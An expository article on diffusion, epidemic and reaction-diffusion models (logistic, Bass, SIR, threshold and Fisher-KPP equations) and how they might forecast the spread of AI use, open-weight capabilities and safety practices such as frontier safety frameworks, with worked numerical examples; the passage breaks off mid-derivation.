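# Reaction-diffusion and epidemic models for forecasting how AI capabilities and safety practices spread

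## What it means for AI capabilities and safety practices to spread

Diffusion models describe mathematically how something spreads through a population. Epidemiologists use them for infections, while economists, sociologists and marketing researchers use them for the adoption of seeds, machines and household goods. They include epidemic models, which describe spread through contact between people, and reaction-diffusion models, which combine local growth with movement through a space and often produce a front that advances like a wave. Applied to artificial intelligence, they describe how quickly the abilities of the best AI systems reach other people, companies and countries, and how quickly precautions against the dangers follow. Little such work exists so far. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), itself a model of boom and bust in AI, lists only a few quantitative models of AI diffusion,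 including a study of American patents and an epidemic-type model of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

### Basic terms

Adoption is when a person, firm, laboratory or government starts to use a technology or practice. Counts of adopters depend on what qualifies as use. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* defines a user as anyone who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the period measured. The company estimates the number from its own usage data and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. On that basis, 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). A student who asked one question in February and a programmer who works with AI all day each count once. Someone who gave it up in March drops out of the next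 quarter's figure, so the figure measures current users, net of dis-adoption (dropping something once adopted), rather than everyone who ever started. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) uses a stricter threshold, weekly use, and gives a figure of at least 700 million people for leading AI systems.

An S-curve describes cumulative adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. The standard example is hybrid corn in Iowa. Farmers adopted it slowly at first, but the whole state had switched by 1942, about 13 years after the seed went on sale, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

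An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, so a user with enough hardware can retrain R1 without asking DeepSeek. The closed frontier consists of the most capable released models whose weights are not public. It includes Anthropic's leading Claude models, which customers use by sending text to a server and getting text back, without receiving a copy of the model. The lag is the time open-weight models take to reach a level of capability after the closed frontier has reached it.

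A safety practice is something a developer does to find or reduce risk. One example is a trial that measures how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Another is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These policies often contain if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, according to a speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a company that does not have the required protections ready halts work on more advanced capabilities until it does. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

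### From hybrid corn to colour television

Modern diffusion research began with a study of hybrid corn in Iowa. In 1942 the state's Agricultural Experiment Station funded a survey by the sociologist Bryce Ryan, whose assistant, Neal Gross, interviewed 300 farmers around two small towns. Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that some farmers had used the seed at least ten years before others, and they wanted to know why. Farmers had usually first heard about the seed from salesmen, but neighbours did most of the persuading. Nearly every later model distinguishes in some way between outside influence and imitation.

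Everett Rogers drew this and much other work together in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He sorted adopters by when they act into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall one of his counterexamples, the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which never caught on even though its supporters thought it easier to use than the standard layout. Such failures matter because researchers mostly fit curves to things that spread, and S-curves from successes alone can't be used to estimate how likely a new thing is to spread.

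Five years before Rogers's book appeared, the economist Zvi Griliches had studied the spread of hybrid corn using acreage data instead of interviews. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each area and described each curve by when it began, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. His data covered 132 districts in 31 states, and Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, gives start dates from 1935 in parts of Iowa and Illinois to 1949 in parts of Alabama. Griliches traced most of the differences between areas to profit. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so farmers on rich land gained more bushels by switching than farmers on poor land, and switched sooner. Ceilings were also higher where hybrids were more profitable. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt carried hybrids, compared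 with 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where the seed paid only on better or irrigated land.

On a map, hybrid corn spread outward from Iowa like a wave. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained this pattern by the supply of seed, without assuming that farmers copied one another across county lines. Breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each locality. A hybrid suited to one growing season did well to the east and west, where seasons have similar lengths, and less well to the north and south, so hybrid corn spread faster along lines of latitude than across them. Seed companies could also enter a district more cheaply once they had served a neighboring one.

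Edwin Mansfield applied the method used for farms to firms, studying twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and the railroads. The time it took for half of the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8, according to Stokey's summary. Adoption was faster where the new equipment was more profitable and slower where it cost more relative to the firm's assets. His sample left out smaller firms, a gap that matters for AI too, since large companies are easier to observe.

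Frank Bass next modelled the spread of consumer goods. In his model, the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought, with one rate for outside influence and one for imitation. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) he tested it on eleven household products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions.

The mathematics in these studies resembles models used in biology. Griliches cited Alfred Lotka's *Elements of Physical Biology* for the S-curve, and Bass's reference list includes a 1960 textbook on population models in ecology and epidemiology. An epidemic spreads slowly at first because few people carry the disease, and slowly at the end because few remain to catch it, so most new cases fall in between. If adopters replace carriers, cumulative adoption follows an S-curve. The analogy is limited because adopters, unlike people who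 catch a disease, weigh the cost of a technology, and that cost can fall over time.

### Four meanings of "AI is spreading"

AI research lacks the agreement that the corn studies had about what was spreading. "AI is spreading" can mean at least four things, each with its own set of possible adopters.

The spread of AI capabilities can mean that more people use AI. The possible adopters are then everyone of working age, more than five billion people, or many millions of businesses if the unit is the firm. Spread can also mean that more developers can build an AI system of a given ability. Perhaps twenty laboratories train models at or near the frontier, but more could reproduce an older level of ability, and their number keeps growing because the cost of reaching a fixed level falls. The number of possible adopters in this sense therefore depends on the date and the level chosen.

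Spread can mean that more actors can download a capable model. An adoption curve does not fit this well, because access jumps from one company to anybody with an internet connection and suitable hardware on the day a developer publishes the weights. Researchers therefore measure the lag before that jump. Downloading and use come afterwards and follow their own curves. Finally, spread can mean that more organisations follow a practice, such as publishing a frontier safety framework or passing a law that requires one. The possible adopters are then about twenty laboratories or about two hundred governments.

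These four can change separately. A shopkeeper in Nairobi who starts using a chatbot adds one to the number of users but doesn't change the other three. When someone in Hangzhou uploads a model's weights, that changes who can obtain a capability worldwide before anyone new has used it.

The standard equations describe smooth averages, so they are less reliable when there are few possible adopters. Langrené and colleagues describe a random version of the Bass model in which each adoption happens by chance, at a rate that rises as others adopt. It approaches the smooth curve only as the number of possible adopters becomes very large. Suppose each of twenty laboratories independently has an even chance of adopting some practice by next December. The expected share is 50%, but the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, so any result between roughly 30% and 70% would be unremarkable.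 For a million people, the standard deviation would be 0.05 points. Imitation makes the small group's results vary even more, because one early adoption, made for reasons peculiar to that company, raises the chances that the others will adopt. A modeller also has at most twenty adoption dates from which to estimate a starting point, a speed and a ceiling.

### Description, explanation and forecast

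A diffusion model can succeed in three ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. The spread of hybrid corn illustrates all three.

A model works as a description if its curve fits the data. Stokey reports that Griliches's curves captured more than 90% of the variation in every district and 99% in many. But a good fit is easy to get, because almost anything that begins near zero, rises and settles at a plateau will look S-shaped, and several different equations will fit it about equally well. Griliches used the logistic curve, the simplest of them, as a convenient summary. He also set each district's ceiling by hand when he could already see most of the curve, which a forecaster looking at AI in its early years cannot do.

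A model explains adoption only if its mechanism is the one that leads people to adopt. Ryan and Gross had heard that neighbours persuaded farmers to plant hybrid corn, while Griliches attributed adoption to profit. He thought that differences in personality and education affected which farmers adopted first but largely cancelled out between regions. Griliches conceded that the two explanations were hard to separate, because poor people and poor corn land went together almost everywhere. The western edge of the Corn Belt was one of the few exceptions. Farmers there were not especially poor but still adopted slowly, which suggests that the quality of the land mattered. Rural sociologists responded with a study of hybrid sorghum in Kansas, where compatibility seemed to matter more than profit.

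Decades later, Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, wrote that he had been "not entirely happy" with a curve driven by the passage of time alone. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a different model, in which better hybrids and cheaper seed raised profitability, and profitability drove adoption. Such a process can produce a rising curve without contagion. The same is true of AI. Because systems improve and the price of a given ability falls each year, use would grow even if no user influenced another. A common shock, such as a law or deadline that moves many adopters at once, can also look like imitation.

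The third test, forecast, is whether the model predicts data that were not used to fit it. Researchers check this out of sample, for instance by fitting a curve to figures up to 2025 and comparing its path with what happened in 2026. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* predicts past sales peaks well, but this is a weaker version of the test because those peaks were already known. Its colour television forecast is a stronger version because later sales could prove it wrong.

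The right test of a model depends on its use. A company planning server capacity for next quarter needs only a forecast. A government that wants to speed up the adoption of safety testing needs to know what drives adoption, because recruiting a respected first adopter helps if laboratories copy each other but does little if cost is holding them back.

### Why the speed matters to forecasters

Much of the interest comes from people worried about misuse. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of building the very best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. A capability that helps a novice attack a power grid may start out in one or two companies but will spread beyond them. She calls the interval before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can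 use the time to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure for new attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. They gain time if developers delay open release or if forecasters recognise earlier that a capability is coming.

How long the buffer lasts depends on how quickly capabilities diffuse, and it affects which policies are worth trying. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that controlling what AI systems can do becomes less feasible as more actors obtain those systems, so preparing society for the consequences becomes more important. Toner adds that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer for that new ability could then be close to zero, which a curve of past lags would not show.

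People who forecast the economic effects of AI also disagree about how quickly it will be adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a central dispute about what would happen if machines reached human-level general ability. One side points to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. The other expects regulators, liability and the slow reorganisation of companies to hold adoption back however capable the systems become. Part of the disagreement is about what to count as adoption. Both sides could be right about the kind they have in mind, since a person can open a website in a minute but a hospital needs years to rebuild its procedures around AI.

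Safety practices also have to reach each new developer before the dangerous capability does. If nine companies are careful but a tenth becomes able to build a dangerous model a year before it starts testing for the danger, the care taken by the first nine offers limited protection.

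## Theory: logistic, Bass and epidemic equations

Whether a safety practice reaches the tenth laboratory in time depends on how fast adoption grows and where it stops. The logistic equation, the simplest one that produces an S-curve, has one number for each:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

Here A is the number of adopters, dA/dt is the number who join per unit of time, and K is the ceiling on A. The growth rate at the start, when A is tiny and the bracket is close to one, is r. With r = 0.7 a year, the number of adopters at first doubles about once a year. The bracket then shrinks as fewer people are left to join. The number joining per year peaks when A reaches half of K, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/r, or a little over six years in this example.

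Griliches used this curve for corn without deriving it from farmers' behavior. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, credits Mansfield with deriving it in 1961. The derivation assumes that only lack of information holds adoption back. People meet in random pairs, and a share P of them have adopted. The chance that a meeting pairs an adopter with a non-adopter is proportional to P(1 − P). If a fixed fraction of those meetings lead the non-adopter to adopt, P grows in proportion to P(1 − P), which is the logistic equation with the whole population as its ceiling.

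### The Bass model

A logistic curve cannot start from zero, because with no adopters there is nobody to learn from. Bass added a second route into adoption:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share still to come. The first bracket is the chance per year that one of these remaining people adopts. Part of it, p, stays the same however many others have adopted, and covers influences such as advertising and news reports. The other part, qF, rises with the number of earlier adopters. Setting p to zero gives back the logistic equation. For a product that starts with no adopters, the solution is:

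F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Marketing researchers often quote averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. Adoption is fastest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is about 6.2 years with these values. By then about 46% of eventual adopters have joined, and another 11% are joining each year. Cumulative adoption is 3.6% after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. Outside influence accounts for about 21% of all adoptions (the share is (p/q)ln(1 + q/p)), and imitation for the rest.

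*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, part of an online marketing research text, gives means from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q. The familiar averages, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, combine the highest p with the lowest q. Lowering p alone to 0.0007 moves the peak from 6.2 years to 16.5, while raising q alone to 0.53 moves it only to 5.1. A forecaster who borrows p from the wrong product can therefore misjudge the timing of the peak by about ten years.

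Not every Bass curve is S-shaped. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn illustrate this pattern with blockbuster films.

### Epidemics and the reproduction number

Neither equation allows anyone to stop. Epidemic models do. The SIR model divides a population into a share s who are susceptible, a share i who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered and cannot catch the disease again:

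ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

An infected person surrounded by susceptible people passes on the disease at rate β and recovers at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. Multiplying β by this duration gives the reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, the average number of new cases that one case causes in a fully susceptible population. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the theory behind the model in 1927. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that people often credit the 1927 paper only with the SIR model, although the paper's general model allows infectiousness to vary in any way with the time since infection. The results below also hold for that general model.

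An outbreak grows at first only if R₀ is above one. As susceptible people run out, each case causes sR₀ new ones instead of R₀, and this falls below one when a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease. For R₀ = 2 that share is half. Infections already under way still cause more, however, so the final share z is higher. It solves the final-size equation:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

Diekmann and colleagues interpret the equation in terms of one person's risk of infection. Over the whole outbreak, that person faces a total exposure of R₀z and escapes infection with probability e^(−R₀z), so the right-hand side is the probability of being infected. In a large population, this must equal the share infected. Solving the equation numerically gives a final share of 18% for R₀ = 1.1, 58% for 1.5, 80% for 2 and 94% for 3. For R₀ = 2, the final share overshoots the 50% threshold by nearly the maximum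 possible amount. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) proves that the overshoot never exceeds 29.84% of the population.

In the logistic and Bass models the modeller has to supply the ceiling, which is hard to estimate early on. In SIR the ceiling follows from R₀, but the modeller cannot infer R₀ from early growth without also knowing how long people stay infectious. Suppose the number of people actively recommending a new coding tool grows at 10% a week in the first month. That growth fits an R₀ of 1.1 if each person recommends the tool for one week on average, and an R₀ of 2 if each does so for ten weeks. The tool would eventually reach 18% of the people who might use it in the first case and 80% in the second.

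The SIS model removes immunity, so that people who recover become susceptible again:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

If R₀ is above one, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R₀, which is 50% for R₀ = 2. Rearranging the model's terms gives a logistic equation with r = β − γ and K = 1 − γ/β. A plateau of 50% on a chart of AI use could therefore mean that the other half of the population has no use for AI, or that people are taking it up and dropping it at equal rates. Keeping users longer would raise the plateau only in the second case. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model with a similar term for adopters who give up. If a tenth of adopters drop out each year and can come back, the average p and q give a plateau of 76% instead of 100%.

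AI use can also dip and then recover, which a logistic or Bass curve cannot show. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, model AI use as the sum of novelty, which fades, and usefulness, which grows towards a ceiling. Use falls after launch if novelty fades faster than usefulness grows. They compared this curve with alternatives mainly on synthetic data, so the comparison is poor evidence that real AI use follows it.

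### What "recovery" could mean for AI

A patient who recovers from measles loses the disease and stops spreading it at about the same time. With AI capabilities and safety practices, these two changes often don't happen together.

Someone who deletes an open-weight model or moves to a newer one could count as recovered from using it. Access has no recovery stage, because a person who deletes the file can download it again, and other people's copies remain after the developer removes the file from its own page. Users usually get the file from a public repository, so the transmission rate β is meaningful only if they hear about the model from each other.

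Since a developer cannot unlearn a training technique, recovery in an epidemic model could mean that the developer stops using the technique, most likely because something better has come along, or stops talking about it. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, use the second meaning in their simulations, where adopters keep the new behaviour permanently but influence their neighbours only for a set time.

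For a safety pledge, recovery would mean dropping the pledge, and SIS fits better than SIR because a company that has dropped one pledge can still adopt another. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, explains that people rarely abandon a new technology for an old one because they have usually paid most of the cost at the start and can't get it back, so the technology is worth keeping even if its benefits are disappointing. Practices are easier to drop because much of what goes into them is time and effort, and because it is hard to tell whether they work. Her example is the quality circle, a regular meeting of workers to solve production problems, which many firms took up and later abandoned. By the same reasoning, a laboratory would give up a published promise more readily than a testing team it had spent years building. SIS can't represent a company that keeps its pledge but weakens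 it, because a person in the model is either infected or not.

### Thresholds and complex contagion

In SIR, a single contact can be enough to pass something on. Threshold models, which Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling developed in the 1970s, instead assume that person j adopts once the number of adopters among j's contacts reaches a threshold θⱼ. Small differences in thresholds can then have large effects. Suppose twenty laboratories all watch one another and have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19. The laboratory with threshold 0 adopts unprompted, which leads the laboratory with threshold 1 to adopt, and so on until all twenty have adopted. If the laboratory with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first laboratory would adopt, although the average threshold would barely change.

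Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call spread a complex contagion if people adopt only after exposure to at least two different sources. Repeated exposure to the same source doesn't count. They suggest that people may wait for several adopters because a practice benefits them only when others share the burden, because it lacks credibility or legitimacy until colleagues adopt it, or because excitement builds in groups. Shared burden and legitimacy could both matter to a laboratory deciding whether to delay a release for safety tests. If non-adopters count against the practice, the threshold is a share of contacts, so a company with many rivals needs more examples than a company with few.

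Complex contagion changes which networks spread a practice fastest. In a ring where each person is in contact with the two nearest neighbours on either side, a single tie across the ring lets a disease jump to the far side and spread from there. That tie can't spread a practice that people adopt only after two of their contacts have, because the person at the other end sees only one adopter. Centola and Macy show that such a practice needs a bridge of three ties. Two connect the first person on the far side to two adopters, and the third connects the next person to one adopter, with the first person as the second. Replacing ties between neighbours with random ones seldom creates such a bridge and can break local reinforcement. On this account, practices that require several adopting contacts spread better through tight clusters than through scattered contacts.

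The result depends heavily on nobody ever adopting below the threshold. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) gave people with one adopting contact a small chance of adopting anyway. For a threshold of two, random ties then speed up the spread, provided this chance is well above one over the square root of the population, which is one in a thousand for a million people. Adoption spreads slowly along the ring through these occasional early adoptions until a stretch of adopters has enough long ties that two of the ties lead to the same distant person. The argument holds only if adopters keep their choice for a while. If people constantly reconsider and drop out, the early adoptions vanish before they can accumulate, and the advantage of clusters returns.

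Wan and colleagues simulated cases between these results by giving every exposure a probability of adoption, lower below the threshold and higher above it. Random ties reach more people, while clustered ties give each person more reinforcement. In most of their simulations, random networks spread the behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks did better by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the combinations of probabilities, mainly those where almost nobody adopts below the threshold and almost everybody adopts above it. Applying this to a safety practice requires knowing how often a laboratory adopts it after seeing just one other do so. Unless that rate is close to zero, contacts between distant groups of developers are likely to help more than closer contact within one group.

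### S-curves without contagion

The main rival account needs no contact between adopters at all. In a rank model, also called a probit model, potential adopters differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts when the gain exceeds the price. A falling price first brings in the few people who gain most, then the many in the middle, and finally the few who gain least. Paul Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* (2000) presents this as the leading alternative to the epidemic model. If G(c) is the share of people whose gain is below c, and c(t) is the price at time t, adoption is:

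F(t) = 1 − G(c(t))

Falling prices can produce a logistic adoption curve even when nobody copies anyone. For example, a tool might cost $800 a year at launch and halve in price every year. Suppose half of its potential users would gain more than $100 a year from it, and the share who would gain more than any price c is 1/(1 + (c/100)²). If people adopt once their gain exceeds the price, adoption starts at 1.5% and reaches 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94% over the next five years. A logistic contagion that starts at 1.5% with r = 1.39 produces the same figures. Anyone who fitted a Bass curve to them would find a large q and might report strong imitation. David derives the general rule that when gains have this kind of distribution and the price falls at a constant percentage rate, adoption follows a logistic curve. Its r is the rate of the price fall multiplied by a number that describes how closely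 gains bunch together.

David had reached this view by studying the mechanical reaper, which saved harvest labour on American grain farms before the Civil War. The reaper was a large fixed cost, so it paid first on farms with many acres of grain. Smaller farms adopted it after labour and machine costs had shifted in its favour and its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, had improved the design, not simply when they heard about it.

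Even a buyer who would gain from a purchase now may wait for a lower price. In David and Olsen's model, a firm buys when the profit from one more period of use equals the interest on the purchase price plus the expected fall in that price. If a machine costs $100,000, interest is 5% and the firm expects the price to drop by $50,000 in a year, a year's use has to be worth about $55,000 to justify buying now. By this reasoning, a firm gains little by delaying a monthly AI subscription but can gain a good deal by delaying a reorganisation around AI. Hall cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that puts the full cost of adopting networked computer systems at about ten times the cost of the hardware.

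A logistic curve can appear even when no firm switches production methods. David describes an industry in which firms with a cheaper method earn more, reinvest their profits and grow faster than their competitors, so the method's share of total output follows an S-curve. He concludes that most of these explanations are "observationally equivalent" in the data economists usually have.

The shape of a curve therefore does not reveal its cause, but the two explanations predict different things when other conditions change. If the price in the $800 example stopped falling after three years, adoption would stay at 50% under the rank model but reach 80% a year later under the contagion model. The rank model also predicts that people with the most to gain will adopt first, while the contagion model predicts that people with the most contact with adopters will. Homophily makes this second difference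 harder to test, because people who stand to gain similar amounts often know each other. Both explanations can be true at once, and Hall notes that combining unequal gains with learning from neighbours reinforces the S-shape.

### Assumptions that AI strains

The basic equations treat the innovation as fixed. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whom Hall draws on, objected that new technologies improve as they spread, partly because users find faults and new applications. The older technology may also improve, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century, and delay its replacement. AI systems change much faster than ships did. Someone who first tries a chatbot today gets a far more capable product than someone who signed up in 2023, so there is little reason to expect p, q or the ceiling to have stayed constant.

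The Bass model also assumes a constant market, according to Lilien and colleagues, who note that later versions let the market grow as prices fall. The pool of possible AI developers also grows as prices fall. Combining different populations in one curve distorts the estimated speed of adoption too. David points out that a single curve for all American corn land would have risen more slowly than the curves for many of its regions, because the regions started in different years. Similarly, a worldwide curve of AI use can look slow even if use rises quickly in each country once it begins.

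Even mixing means that anyone can come into contact with anyone else. In practice, developers hear more from former colleagues and people who work in the same language. Models that add space or networks try to represent this. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016), a review of simulations that track each adopter separately, describes the Bass model's lack of individual interactions as an important drawback.

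The equations also assume that adopters decide independently, apart from the influence of earlier adopters. A common shock breaks this assumption, such as an employer's contract that gives 100,000 people an AI assistant on the same morning. The Bass model also doesn't account for how one innovation can depend on another. Lilien and colleagues give the example of multimedia software, which could spread only as people bought more powerful computers.

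Multi-generation models are the standard reply to the problem of a changing innovation. Norton and Bass set out the best-known one in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987). Each generation has its own launch date and follows a Bass curve, and it attracts new users while also taking over users of the generation before. With two generations, and counting one unit per user, the numbers in use are:

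S₁ = m₁F(t₁)(1 − F(t₂))

S₂ = F(t₂)(m₂ + m₁F(t₁))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times since each launch, m₁ is the number of people who would eventually adopt the first generation, and m₂ is the number of additional people whom only the second can attract. Suppose m₁ is 100 million and m₂ is 50 million, the second generation arrives five years after the first, and both have the average p and q. The first generation has 33 million users when the second launches. Five years later, the first has 54 million and the second has 43 million. After another five years, the first has 18 million and the second has 120 million. The total number of users rises throughout, but a chart of the first generation alone would show rapid dis-adoption.

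*A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* separates people who upgrade from people who skip the old generation and start with the new one, which the original model does not do. For AI, this distinguishes growth in the number of users from existing users moving to a better model. A larger difficulty is that a forecaster has to supply the launch date and additional market of every future generation. Companies release AI models several times a year, and a provider can switch millions of chatbot users to a new model overnight without any of them deciding to adopt it.

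## Theory: reaction-diffusion waves and networks

The logistic, Bass and SIR equations track how many people have adopted something but not where those people are. Reaction-diffusion models add location. Ronald Fisher published the best-known one in 1937 to describe how an advantageous gene spreads through a population living along a line, such as a coast. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrovsky and Nikolai Piskunov analysed the same type of equation that year, so mathematicians call it the Fisher-KPP equation:

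∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + ru(1 − u)

Here u is the share of people at position x who have adopted by time t. The reaction term, ru(1 − u), is logistic growth at each place. The diffusion term, which contains D, spreads adoption between places. It is positive wherever adoption is lower than the average just to either side, so adoption can begin in a place where it would not have started without outside influence.

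D depends on how far and how often people move. Suppose everyone moves a distance h left or right, with equal probability, once every τ years. The new share at x is the average of the old shares at x − h and x + h, which differs from the old share at x by about (h²/2) ∂²u/∂x². Dividing this difference by τ gives the rate of change, so D = h²/(2τ). For example, if people move about 141 kilometres left or right once a year, D is about 10,000 square kilometres a year.

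### Why the front moves at 2√(rD)

Together the two terms produce a travelling wave, a front that moves at constant speed and keeps its shape. Its speed depends on what happens far ahead of the front, where u is so small that u(1 − u) is almost equal to u. Suppose adoption there falls off exponentially with distance and the whole pattern moves to the right at speed c, so that u = e^(−a(x − ct)). Putting this into the equation gives:

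c = Da + r/a

The number a measures how steeply adoption falls off. The speed is lowest when a = √(r/D), which makes both terms equal to √(rD) and gives c = 2√(rD). A slower front is impossible because u would oscillate around zero, and a share of people cannot be negative. A front that starts from a limited area settles at this minimum speed. With r = 1 per year and D = 10,000 square kilometres per year, it advances 200 kilometres per year.

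Because of the square root, doubling the speed takes four times as much local growth or diffusion. In the example, the zone where adoption is between 10% and 90% is nearly 900 kilometres wide and takes about 4.4 years to pass any one place. The logistic equation gives almost the same time, so you can't tell from one town's adoption curve whether a wave came through. But once the front has formed, it covers the same distance each year, so the total number of adopters along the line grows by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage.

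Thinly scattered early adopters ahead of the front can speed it up. If adoption there initially falls off exponentially with distance at a rate of ½√(r/D), the formula gives a speed of 250 kilometres a year instead of 200.

### Waves on the map

Geographers developed a similar picture from farm records. Torsten Hägerstrand's 1953 study included Swedish farmers' use of government subsidies for improved pasture, which the Computational Model Library's *Torsten Hägerstrand's Spatial Innovation Diffusion Model* recreates. Hägerstrand described each farmer's contacts with a contact field, a five-by-five grid of cells centred on the farmer. The probability that the farmer's next contact lives in a given cell falls with distance. Random draws then decide who tells whom. Adopters form a dense cluster with thin edges, which Hägerstrand compared to a nebula. When contacts are short compared with the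 size of the map, the average of many such simulations behaves roughly like a reaction-diffusion equation. According to *Spatial diffusion and spatial statistics* (2015), later researchers found problems with how well the simulations matched Hägerstrand's own data.

Richard Morrill described adoption explicitly as a wave in 1970, with examples such as tuberculosis controls in farming areas. In 1977 Haynes and colleagues added diffusion to the Bass model:

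∂N/∂t = (p + qN)(1 − N) + D(∂²N/∂x² + ∂²N/∂y²)

N is the share of adopters at a point on a two-dimensional map. *An innovation diffusion model of a local electricity network* (Hattam and Vukadinović Greetham, 2017) shows that substituting N = (1 + p/q)u − p/q turns this equation into Fisher's equation with r = p + q. The minimum wave speed is then 2√(D(p + q)), or 128 kilometres a year with the average p and q from marketing research and the same D as before.

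With this substitution, u is p/(p + q) when N is zero, or about 7% with those averages. Unlike in Fisher's model, u is therefore above zero even ahead of the front, because advertising and news are already persuading people everywhere. If nobody has adopted at the start, adoption rises equally at every point and no wave forms. If a few early adopters live in one town, a front moving at 128 kilometres a year covers about 800 kilometres in the 6.2 years that distant places need to reach their peak adoption rate without it. A chatbot that opens in most countries on the same day, with press coverage in all of them, is closer to this case than to the spread of Fisher's gene.

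Hattam and Vukadinović Greetham applied the model to solar panels among 9,484 households in Bracknell, England. They knew of 52 homes with panels and assigned panels to another 100 at random. They didn't know p or q, so they tried several pairs of values that would each bring adoption to 99% in 30 years. Strong imitation with little outside influence produced dense clusters around the first panels and 3,382 adopters after eight years. With outside influence a hundred times stronger and imitation somewhat weaker, there were 2,688 adopters. The simulations had no later adoption data to match, so they only illustrate the equation.

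Even real data showing a front on a map would not establish that people copied their neighbours. Hybrid corn spread outward from Iowa, yet Griliches attributed the pattern to where seed companies chose to develop and sell hybrids. Barriers offer a way to test for copying. *Spatial Diffusion*, a set of UCSB geography notes, distinguishes barriers that stop, deflect or weaken a wave. If adoption depends on conversation, a language border should slow it, but if it depends on falling prices, places with similar incomes on both sides of the border should adopt at similar times.

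### What could serve as space for AI

Distance in kilometres still matters for some kinds of adoption. Hypergeo's *Spatial diffusion*, a geography reference article, argues that instant communication has reduced the delay in hearing about an innovation, but differences between places still affect how long people take to act on the news. Hägerstrand responded similarly to people who thought easy travel and communication had made space less relevant. In his preface to *Diffusion of Technologies and Social Behavior*, a volume edited by Nakicenovic and Grübler (1991), he wrote that "there is more to space than mere distance" and argued that only maps can show where an innovation is missing. He thought that networks probably also have their own centres and channels of spread, but that these are very difficult to study with data.

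For AI developers, links between organisations may define distance better than geography does. A laboratory in London could be closer to one in San Francisco that employs its former staff than to a software company across the street. Distance can also mean a difference in ability. In *Spatio-Temporal Patterns for a Generalized Innovation Diffusion Model*, Hashemi, Hongler and Gallay (2018) note that models like theirs can replace physical distance with an abstract scale such as technological advance.

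A space is useful for forecasting if things reach nearby points before distant ones and researchers measure the distances independently of the adoption dates. If they instead place laboratories on a chart according to when each adopted a practice, they will find a perfect wave that can't predict anything because it only restates the dates.

### A front in capability

*Faster is More Different* (Baek, Durang and Kim, 2013) analyses the case where the space is a line of technical level. Each of infinitely many actors uses an idea of some quality x. When actors meet someone with a better idea, they can recognise it and adopt it at no cost, and this imitation is the reaction. Actors also explore by taking small random steps that are as likely to make their idea worse as better, and this exploration is the diffusion.

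To see how this leads to Fisher's equation, pick any level x and let U be the share of actors above it. An actor below x rises past it when it copies one above x, so imitation makes U grow in proportion to U(1 − U). Adding exploration gives:

∂U/∂t = D ∂²U/∂x² + (k/2)U(1 − U)

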